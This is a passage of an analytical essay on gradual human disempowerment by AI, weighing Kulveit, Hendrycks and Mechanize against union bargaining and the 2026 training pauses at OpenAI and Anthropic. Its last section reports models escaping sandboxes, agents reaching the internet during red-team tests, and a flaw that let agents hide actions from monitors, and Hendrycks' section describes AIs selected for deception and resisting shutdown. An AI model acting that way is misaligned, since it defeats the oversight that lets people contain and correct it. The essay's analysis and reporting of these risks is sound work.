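A firm can let AI do the work while people keep making the decisions, so the selection premise also requires that such firms lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. They expect the same of countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning.

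The size of the disadvantage would depend on what the oversight costs and what it prevents. The manager deciding whether AI agents may sign purchase orders could calculate it. Suppose her firm would make $50,000 a month if no order had to wait for her approval, and each bad order she stops would have cost the firm $3,000.

| Monthly effect of requiring her signature | Agent makes two bad orders a month | Agent makes one bad order every three months | Same agent, impatient customers |
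|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost while orders wait | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of her time | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Losses she prevents | $6,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net effect | +$2,500 | −$2,500 | −$20,500 |

While the agent is unreliable, competition favours the firm that keeps the signature. As the agent improves, the signature begins to cost more than it saves, so progress in AI increases the pressure to drop it. In the middle column, keeping the signature reduces the firm's profit by only 5 percent. An owner who prefers to keep a person in charge could afford that for a long time, as the firms with the worse stock system could. In the last column, it reduces profit by 41 percent, and the owner has much less choice.

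Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which case is typical. Displacement that happens "eventually" could take five years or two hundred, and slow displacement leaves time for new laws. The table also leaves out harm to people outside the firm. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it might drop a check that prevents rare disasters even when the check is worth far more to everyone else than it costs.

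*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the competition would be strong enough to disempower the people at the top. It points out that a few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and asks why the dozens of people who control them would compete until they lost control themselves. These people deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and their AI systems, if truthful, could warn them. Kulveit replied in the comments that dozens of people do not control a state or a large corporation in this sense. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation.

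A board may well replace a chief executive who ignores profits, which supports Kulveit's reply. But boards and shareholders are people too, and the reply does not explain why they would all prefer an outcome that was bad for every one of them. Kulveit would need to show that they are in a situation like that of the blocked drainage ditch, where each village does better by staying at home whatever the other does.

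People also have reasons besides competition to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers may like officials who don't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conscience. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. People may turn to AI companions for their endless patience. Many of these changes could spread even if nobody lost a contract or a war by refusing them.

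### Why institutions served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit gives his shortest version of the argument, which does not mention competition. He argues that institutions are aligned with people mostly because people are extremely useful to them, so we should expect institutions to become less aligned when human thought stops being useful.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with automated security forces would not need such officers to cooperate. Workers can strike because employers need them, and they shape what firms produce by spending their wages. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that an ideology that ruined its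 followers tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems could spread would not need its human followers to thrive.

They use oil states as the main evidence that leverage can disappear. A government that lives on oil money needs less tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This can happen without competitive selection, since a ruler who strikes oil stops needing taxpayers even if he has no rivals. In the same way, a world government with no competitors could automate its offices and police for convenience, and its citizens would still lose their leverage over it. The premise of lost leverage could therefore be true even if competition were weak.

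The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one. Institutions that people built while they had leverage may last after they lose it, as universal suffrage did in Britain and the United States after they ended conscription.

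Few employers or armies need pensioners, yet governments in rich democracies treat them fairly well, largely because they vote. Pensioners also depend on younger people who count the votes, staff the hospitals and expect to grow old themselves. Their example shows that people don't have to be useful to be treated well, but it doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody were useful.

The claim that institutions serve people now is also open to dispute. The 2026 essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions work well to begin with. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), who studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites, the citizens generally lost. The essay argues that dependence on AI will take hold faster where institutions already fail to correct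 known problems. However, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, so the two groups' influence is hard to tell apart. If the essay is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and are less able to defend it.

### Whether everyone would lose, or only most people

Labour earns about 60 percent of national income in the United States. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines did all the work, this share would go to the owners of capital, who are also human. These owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. The likely result would be extreme inequality among people, with a small group still in control.

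Kulveit answers that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that income can be collected in someone's name without giving that person any say. In the thirteenth century the English king had great influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect the duties for "His Majesty", who now decides neither the rates nor the spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost their position to entrepreneurs.

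Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. This history supports Kulveit's point that formal ownership can outlast control, but not the idea that owners would fail to notice they were losing control. It also shows power passing from some people to others, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. The premise of lost leverage is therefore a good reason to worry about people who live on wages, but a weaker reason to think that the owners of AI companies would end up powerless too.

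### How losses reinforce each other

People who lost their wages could still ask the government to support them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would leave them with less power over the government. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. If it were funded by taxes from AI companies instead and paid its citizens an income, it would have leverage over those citizens. The companies could also use their growing profits to lobby for rules that suited them.

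*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an investment fund and letting them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a yearly government decision. Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. When oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters then elected a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature has not returned to the old formula. The payments did depend on politicians, as Kulveit would expect, but they never stopped, and politicians had to answer for the cut at an election.

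*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people suffer several losses at once and also lose, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence. More automation does not by itself show that this would happen. Subramanyam Sahoo has tried to supply the missing step in a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises. He argues that people delegate because they are less efficient than AI, their skills then decay, and eventually they can no longer resist. Pilots who rely on autopilots do lose some manual skill, but airlines can make them practise. Nobody has shown that a whole society would lose the ability to relearn.

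People might also keep what matters to them without making the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could control the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, as a patient can control her treatment without knowing how to operate. But a patient can change surgeons, so the comparison fails if people have no alternative to the AI systems.

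### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are much the same as the conditions for selection among firms. He expects AI systems to meet these conditions because firms will adapt the systems to different purposes, developers will build new versions from old ones, and customers will adopt some systems more than others.

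He expects the systems that spread best to be "selfish", meaning they tend to increase their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better. An agent that has become essential to a firm's daily operations is more likely to last than one the firm can easily switch off.

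Hendrycks cites an equation, named after George Price, that describes this kind of change. If copies keep the traits of the original, then in each round:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

Suppose that 90 of 100 agents have the strict rule and 10 have the loose one, and that in each round firms make 1.1 copies of every strict agent and 1.3 of every loose one. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Dividing it by the average number of copies, 1.12, shows that the loose agents' share rises by about 1.6 percentage points in the first round, from 10 to 11.6 percent. They become the majority in the fourteenth round, which takes fourteen years if a round lasts a year but fourteen months if it lasts a month. This is why Hendrycks thinks that the number of generations matters more than the amount of time.

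With the same numbers, the process would stop if developers found and corrected one loose agent in six in every round. The loose agents would then leave only about 1.08 uncorrected copies each, and their share would shrink. Hendrycks's second condition, that later versions resemble earlier ones, holds for AI in general but need not hold for a trait that developers are trying to remove.

Customers and developers also do much of the selecting among AI systems. Over thousands of years, people have mostly bred dogs that like people, but they have also bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because breeders were selecting for the shape of the face. Hendrycks makes a similar point about AI when he distinguishes being useful from only seeming useful. Developers can correct the faults they notice, so the faults most likely to spread are those that look like good work.

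His historical evidence shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems were becoming selfish. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, performed better and were harder to understand.

His definition of "selfish" is also very broad. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. Almost any successful AI system is selfish in this sense, so it is easy to show that selection favours selfish systems. The claim that selection favours systems that deceive people or resist being switched off is more worrying, and needs separate evidence.

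If Hendrycks is right, though, the case for gradual disempowerment becomes stronger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on truthful AI advisers to warn the powerful, but selection among AI systems might remove those advisers.

### Mechanize and the welcome for full automation

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely determined the future. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can slow the stream but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

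Part of their evidence is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted papers for a telephone to the patent office on 14 February 1876. These cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person. But the inventors in each pair had learned much the same science and wanted to serve similar markets, so the cases don't show that societies with different aims would have invented the same things. Nor do they show how people will use an invention, which still involves choices like the one between record-playback and numerical control.

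Barnett and colleagues argue that, in the long run, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A vacuum cleaner, for example, helps a person clean a room, but someone still has to be there. A robot that cleans by itself needs no one present, so a company could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades or more to give anyone an advantage. They claim only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this unfalsifiable because, whenever people give up a technology, anyone could say its advantage must not have been decisive. The objection is fair if we judge the advantage only afterwards. It would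 be weaker if Barnett and colleagues said in advance how large an advantage has to be, but they do not.

Drago also compares Barnett and colleagues to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Their essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. This is consistent with their argument, because they say that people can still choose whether to speed up the outcome, and Cohen thought revolution would be inevitable because of what people would do. But their company benefits if engineers believe that refusing to help makes no difference.

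Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could help people live much longer. Yet earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People would then have to live on investments, charity or government payments. Mechanize argues that these would be generous, because the rich already pay for large welfare programmes that they would have abolished if they could.

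Kulveit and colleagues would accept much of what Barnett and colleagues say about competition and automation, but would reply that governments set up these welfare programmes while they still needed their citizens. The two sides differ mainly over citizens' loss of leverage, which *The future of AI is already written* does not discuss.

### Which versions are determinist

| | Technology develops autonomously | Technology shapes society | The outcome is inevitable |
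|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Yes | Only if nobody intervenes |
| Hendrycks | Not at first, but perhaps once AI systems design their successors | Yes | Only without wide coordination |
| Barnett and colleagues | Largely | Yes | Yes, apart from the timing |

Kulveit and colleagues attribute disempowerment to people and organisations that follow their own incentives, so they do not make the autonomy claim. Jedlička points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress, so they leave the direction of the technology largely unexplained. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's 2015 article on competition, and their sentence about those who resist sounds like a claim of inevitability. But they also say that intervention is still possible and call for international coordination, though they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

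Hendrycks similarly says that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on. He comes closer to the autonomy claim when he describes AI systems that develop new AI systems with little human influence. Technology would then be changing by a process of its own, which was not true of the steam engine or the machine tool.

Only Barnett and colleagues make all three claims, and even they allow for delay. They say that human cloning has been possible for about a generation but that nobody has used it.

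## Whether conflict and institutions could redirect AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence only if nobody intervenes. Jedlička thinks many people will intervene, because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. He considers gradual scenarios unlikely to come true as written because they leave out this resistance.

Jedlička criticises two of these scenarios, *Gradual Disempowerment* and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh expects smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to build up until some event triggers a collapse.

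### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In both scenarios, every loss leads to further losses. But feedback can also slow a process, for example if people who lose their jobs elect a government that taxes automation. Jedlička says the scenarios omit this kind of feedback and treat people as onlookers.

Jedlička adds that people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could bring new laws or unrest before the systems had done much. He calls such a break a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms society.

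Resistance would also provoke opposition. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", whose wages depend on AI companies, opposed by a bloc of people who have lost work or independence because of AI. The loyalists would have more money and probably better access to politicians, so mobilisation could strengthen the companies as easily as restrain them.

Lock-in, which makes early decisions hard to reverse, can also work for or against people. Jedlička's example is the width of railway track in Britain, which Parliament settled with the Gauge Act of 1846. The commissioners who advised Parliament had found that trains on the broad gauge were faster, but the narrower gauge already had about seven times as much track. A rule that kept people in charge of certain decisions could become just as hard to undo, and so could reliance on a tax office that only AI systems knew how to run.

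Jedlička expects countries to take different paths. He thinks labour protections and social insurance may let the European Union soften the shock of lost jobs, while the Communist Party's control of the economy lets China's government steer how firms use AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

Jedlička does not predict that the resisters would win. He grants that a failed revolt might entrench the people in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. These concessions make his view hard to test, because a decade of calm and a decade of riots would fit it equally well.

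### Whether resistance would still work

This criticism is partly fair, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about social movements and describe the final outcome as global and permanent. But they do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, and explain why each might stop working. Employers could replace strikers with AI, consumers with less money would have less power to punish companies, and a government with enough surveillance might predict unrest and stop it early.

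"Gradual Disempowerment" also considers whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check, and argues that using one to correct another can simply move the problem. If a government controls AI-made media to protect its citizens' culture, it gains power over what they believe, and they depend more on the government's good intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues also allow that countries may make different choices. They worry that some countries will give up profits from AI to protect their citizens' influence, and that the strongest economies will then be those whose citizens have the least say. Jedlička treats differences between countries as a reason to expect several futures, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce how many of those futures last.

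The two sides disagree less about whether people will resist than about whether resistance will succeed. Jedlička's historical examples support both sides. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of the early 1830s had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could afford to do without them because labour was cheap in winter, when threshing was done.

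### Building AI to assist workers

Noble argued that there was more than one way to automate a machine tool. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about technology in general, including AI, in *Power and Progress* (2023). They say firms can use new technology to replace workers or to give them better information and new tasks. They also say workers share in the gains only if they have some bargaining power. The historian Robert Allen estimated that in early industrial Britain, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

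Acemoglu and Johnson think that government policy encourages firms to replace workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more and, after its 2017 tax reform, equipment and software at only about 5 percent. If we treat these taxes as surcharges, a worker who costs $40,000 before tax costs her employer $50,000. Software that does the same job for between $40,000 and about $47,600 before tax is then cheaper for the employer, even though it uses more resources than she does.

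A government that taxed labour and software equally would change which method competition favours, without requiring any employer to sacrifice profit out of principle. But if the software cost only $5,000, employers would choose it under either tax system.

Evidence from industrial robots suggests that institutions also matter. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found that each additional robot per thousand American workers reduced wages by about 0.4 percent. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots caused no net job loss in Germany, partly because many workers moved to other tasks at the same firm. German workers have more say in such moves than American workers, through unions and elected works councils. But Germany also makes and exports robots, so bargaining may not explain the whole difference.

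The argument from design is weaker for AI than for machine tools. Record-playback and numerical control required different equipment, but the same language model that helps an auditor draft a report can often draft it without her. Much of the choice between helping workers and replacing them therefore belongs to the employer who uses the model, rather than to the engineers who build it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will have time to make such choices. They distinguish inventing AI methods from reorganising work around them, which they expect to take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and workflows. They explicitly reject technological determinism, and expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

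Individuals can adopt AI much faster than organisations can change. AI had reached email, editing software and screenwriting programs within four years of ChatGPT's release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026). Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, that doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who never claim that disempowerment will be quick. Slow adoption gives people more time to bargain, but it may also cause fewer of the sudden shocks that bring protesters together.

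### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. According to the union's account in VICE's *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI*, the studios had refused its request that they not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, and had offered annual meetings about technology instead. The strike lasted nearly five months, and Hollywood's actors were also on strike for part of that time. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99 percent of voting members approved the resulting contract.

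The writers did not get a ban on AI. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they won these terms:

- Studios may not require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees.
- Studios must tell a writer if material they give her came from AI.
- Text written by AI doesn't count as a writer's work, and it can't reduce a writer's pay or credit.

The rule on pay removes one reason to replace writers. Suppose a studio pays $150,000 for a first draft and $60,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could save $90,000 by generating the draft with AI and hiring a writer only to rewrite it. Under the contract, the studio has to pay her as the first writer, so it saves nothing on her fee. The union did not need to stop the studio from owning or using the software.

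The contract does less about competition among writers. In a 2026 Substack post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, television writer Dara Resnik called the use of AI "pervasive". She refuses to use it for work that studios hire her to do, but uses it to develop her own projects. Justin Trevor Winters, a screenwriter and professor, said AI helped him find a one-sentence pitch for a "Popeye" project that sold within weeks. If pitches developed with AI sell better, other writers will feel pressure to use it before any studio has hired them.

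Writers also lost work after the strike, though AI does not seem to have been the main reason. WGA's *Employment Data Sheds a Light on Contraction's Impact* (2025) reports that 37 percent fewer series under its contract aired in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* puts the number of remaining television writing jobs at 1,819. The union blamed viewers cancelling cable, cuts in streaming, and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. The Los Angeles Times' *We checked in with Hollywood writers a year after the strike* (2024) reports that writers had noticed the decline long before the strike. Their contract governed how studios could treat the writers they hired, but did not prevent studios from hiring fewer of them.

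The union reached its next contract in April 2026 without a strike, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). According to the WGA's summary, writers kept their 2023 protections and gained one more. Studios that license scripts, or the shows made from them, for training commercial AI systems must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment for writers. The right to ask for talks does not guarantee payment, and it resembles the annual meetings that the studios offered before the 2023 strike.

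Health insurance was a central issue in the 2026 talks because fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the union's health fund. The union won at least $321 million for the fund over four years, although members will also pay more. Of those who voted, 90 percent approved the contract, according to WGA (2026). With fewer members working, the union had more urgent things to bargain for than new limits on AI.

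### The dockworkers

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States negotiated over machines that already existed, such as semi-automated cranes. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike for three days in October 2024, closing dozens of ports and raising shipping prices. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days but chose not to. The dockworkers returned to work after employers agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years, with the dispute over automation to be settled by 15 January 2025.

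The raise made that dispute more important, because a union that wins higher pay without any control over machines gives employers a stronger reason to buy them. The top wage was to rise from $39 to $63 an hour, so automating a full-time job of 2,000 hours a year would save an employer $126,000 a year in wages instead of $78,000.

The union also had political help. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* reports that Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders in December 2024 and said the money automation saved was not worth the harm to American workers.

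The two sides agreed a week before the deadline. An unnamed source cited in Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) said that ports got more freedom to introduce new technology, but had to hire new workers when they did and could not automate fully. According to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), nearly 99 percent of voters approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

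Union leaders overstated the deal when they called it full protection against machines that replace jobs. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a harsh critic of the union's leadership, notes that employers can still bring in partly automated equipment under joint committees of managers and union officials. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, which covers the labour movement more sympathetically, also describes the terms as an expansion of existing protections. The dockworkers in effect accepted machines that need some people and ruled out those that need almost none. Acemoglu and Johnson want workers to have this kind of choice.

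In an earlier bargain of this kind, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers introduce machinery in 1960 in return for a $29 million fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. The shipping container then eliminated most of the work of loading loose cargo. The agreement made the change much easier for the men already on the docks, but far fewer dockworkers now handle much more freight.

### Rivals that the contract does not cover

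Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers who win in one place lose to rivals elsewhere. How soon this happens depends on the product. A fully automated port in China can't unload a ship in New Jersey. Some cargo could go through Canada or the West Coast instead, but most East Coast importers would pay the higher price. A script or a film can come from anywhere, so the writers have less protection.

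In February 2026, Hollywood studios found that ByteDance's video generator Seedance was producing scenes with characters they owned, including SpongeBob SquarePants. Their trade association demanded that ByteDance, a Chinese company, stop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026), the two sides announced in August that ByteDance had strengthened its safeguards. So a foreign rival changed its product even though no union contract covered it. ByteDance had a reason to settle because it had been trying to win customers among filmmakers.

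The agreement mainly protects the studios. It is also hard to assess, because neither side has published the safeguards. Even if the safeguards work perfectly, people can still use Seedance to make cheap films with new characters and without union writers.

Directors have a similar problem. Their union reached its own four-year agreement with the studios in June 2026, and DGA (2026) lists AI among its three priorities. In TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*, the union's president, the film director Christopher Nolan, praised the new limits on AI. But he said the union could not defend directors' films against AI companies in court, because the studios own the copyright in nearly all of them. He also accused companies of portraying AI as a monster beyond anyone's control to avoid answering for what it does.

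Workers can try to coordinate across borders, as states do with arms treaties. In November 2025 the ILA met dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to plan joint opposition to port automation. Such an alliance could keep ship owners from playing one port off against another, as long as dockworkers everywhere could still stop the ships.

### Power that does not come from working

Strikes work because employers lose money when workers stay home. If AI could do the work, a strike would cost the employer little, and the threat of one would no longer back any of the contracts above. Bargaining cases from the 2020s therefore can't show that people would keep their influence if AI could replace them in nearly everything.

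Bargaining power need not shrink in step with the number of workers. In November 2026 about 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach came close to striking in a contract dispute that was not about automation. They made up about 2 percent of their union's members at the ports. But the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026) reports that thousands of dockworkers were likely to refuse to cross their picket line, and the employers settled on the day the contract was due to expire. The guards had power because they were supported by dockworkers whom the ports could not replace, so the same 250 guards could stop very little if machines did the dockworkers' jobs.

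People also have power that does not depend on their jobs. They can vote, go to court, own property, and control the land and electricity that AI needs. Trump could have valued the dockworkers' political support even if the ports had not needed their labour. In July 2026 the writers' union sued to stop Paramount from merging with Warner Brothers, and a court can rule for the writers even though it does not depend on their labour. *Writers guild* (Bode 2026) quotes the union's argument that the merged company could hold down writers' pay and make fewer shows.

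Local residents have used this kind of power against AI. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to AI data centers, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of these projects will move to another county. But developers can't train AI systems without data centers and electricity, and in most places these require permits.

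Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these powers also depend on people being needed. For example, judges and police officers enforce the law, and governments might replace them with AI. They still propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems can own, and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for people to keep taking part. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a company gains more by evading a limit that costs it more profit.

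People could use the bargaining power they have now to win things that will outlast it, such as laws or part ownership of AI companies. The writers and dockworkers mostly used theirs for wages, health insurance and rules that expire with their contracts. That was reasonable for people with bills to pay, and no single union could have changed who owns AI companies. But both contracts end in 2030, and if studios and ports need fewer people by then, the unions will have less power to renew their rules on AI.

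## Whether AI firms can hold back or must keep pace

Unlike the employers that signed the writers' and dockworkers' contracts, the leading AI companies are not bound by any contract limiting how quickly they may train new models. Their conduct is therefore a more direct test of Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist competitive pressure eventually lose to those who do not. In 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped some of their training to work on safety.

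### What each view predicts

If competition forces AI firms to keep pace, a firm that slows down alone should lose customers, staff, investors or its technical lead. Expecting this, its leaders would keep any pause short and drop promises that might force a long one.

If an AI company's leaders have real discretion, a pause should last as long as they think the safety problem requires, and the company should be able to absorb the cost. Companies in similar positions should also behave differently under different leaders.

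Executives can be expected to ask for everyone to slow down together, whether they feel trapped by competition or simply want rivals to give up as much as they do. What companies gave up, and what happened to them afterwards, is therefore better evidence than what their executives said. But a short pause that did a firm no harm would not refute the view that competition traps firms, because a small disadvantage can take decades to ruin one.

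### Promises and pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous AI capabilities. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company known for caution thus made its caution depend on its rivals' progress, as the compulsion view predicts. But the change shows only what Anthropic expected to lose by pausing, and that expectation could have been wrong. Dafoe calls this kind of adaptation, made before the competitive test arrives, vicarious selection.

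In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. If they had only wanted an excuse to keep racing, they probably would not have asked a government to help develop ways to slow down. But they were describing a pressure they felt, and their companies had not yet tested its strength by stopping.

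A report that Fudan University in Shanghai has summarised gives the reasoning behind their fear. If one laboratory stops while the others continue, it falls behind technically and commercially, and the world is no safer, because the others build the dangerous system anyway. The second point goes beyond the ordinary argument from competition, since a mill owner who refused to use a harsh machine at least spared his own workers, while a laboratory that stops alone may not achieve the safety it stopped for.

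In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step that doesn't slow development. The day before the essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

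Governments were less willing to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Competition with China may not be the only reason for Trump's refusal, since finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reports that he also plays down the need for more safeguards. Someone who thinks the safeguards are unnecessary would refuse to slow down even if China had no AI industry.

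### The pauses

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

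During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

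It is unclear whether the pause ended because the work was done or because waiting was expensive. OpenAI says it fixed what its tests found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

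Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training in August after an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, this time without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

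If a company has a lead of three months, or 91 days, and its rivals keep moving at the same speed, the pauses would use up these shares of it:

| Pause in 2026 | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | At least 46% |

These shares are upper estimates, because the companies did not stop everything. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has continued smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred others. That may set it back more than the six weeks, because the engineers won't necessarily return to improving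 models in January.

Leaders had some discretion to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without waiting for each other, and Anthropic chose a much longer delay even though nothing had gone wrong. But no pause came close to using up a company's lead, and Amodei still calls a full halt "infeasible and undesirable".

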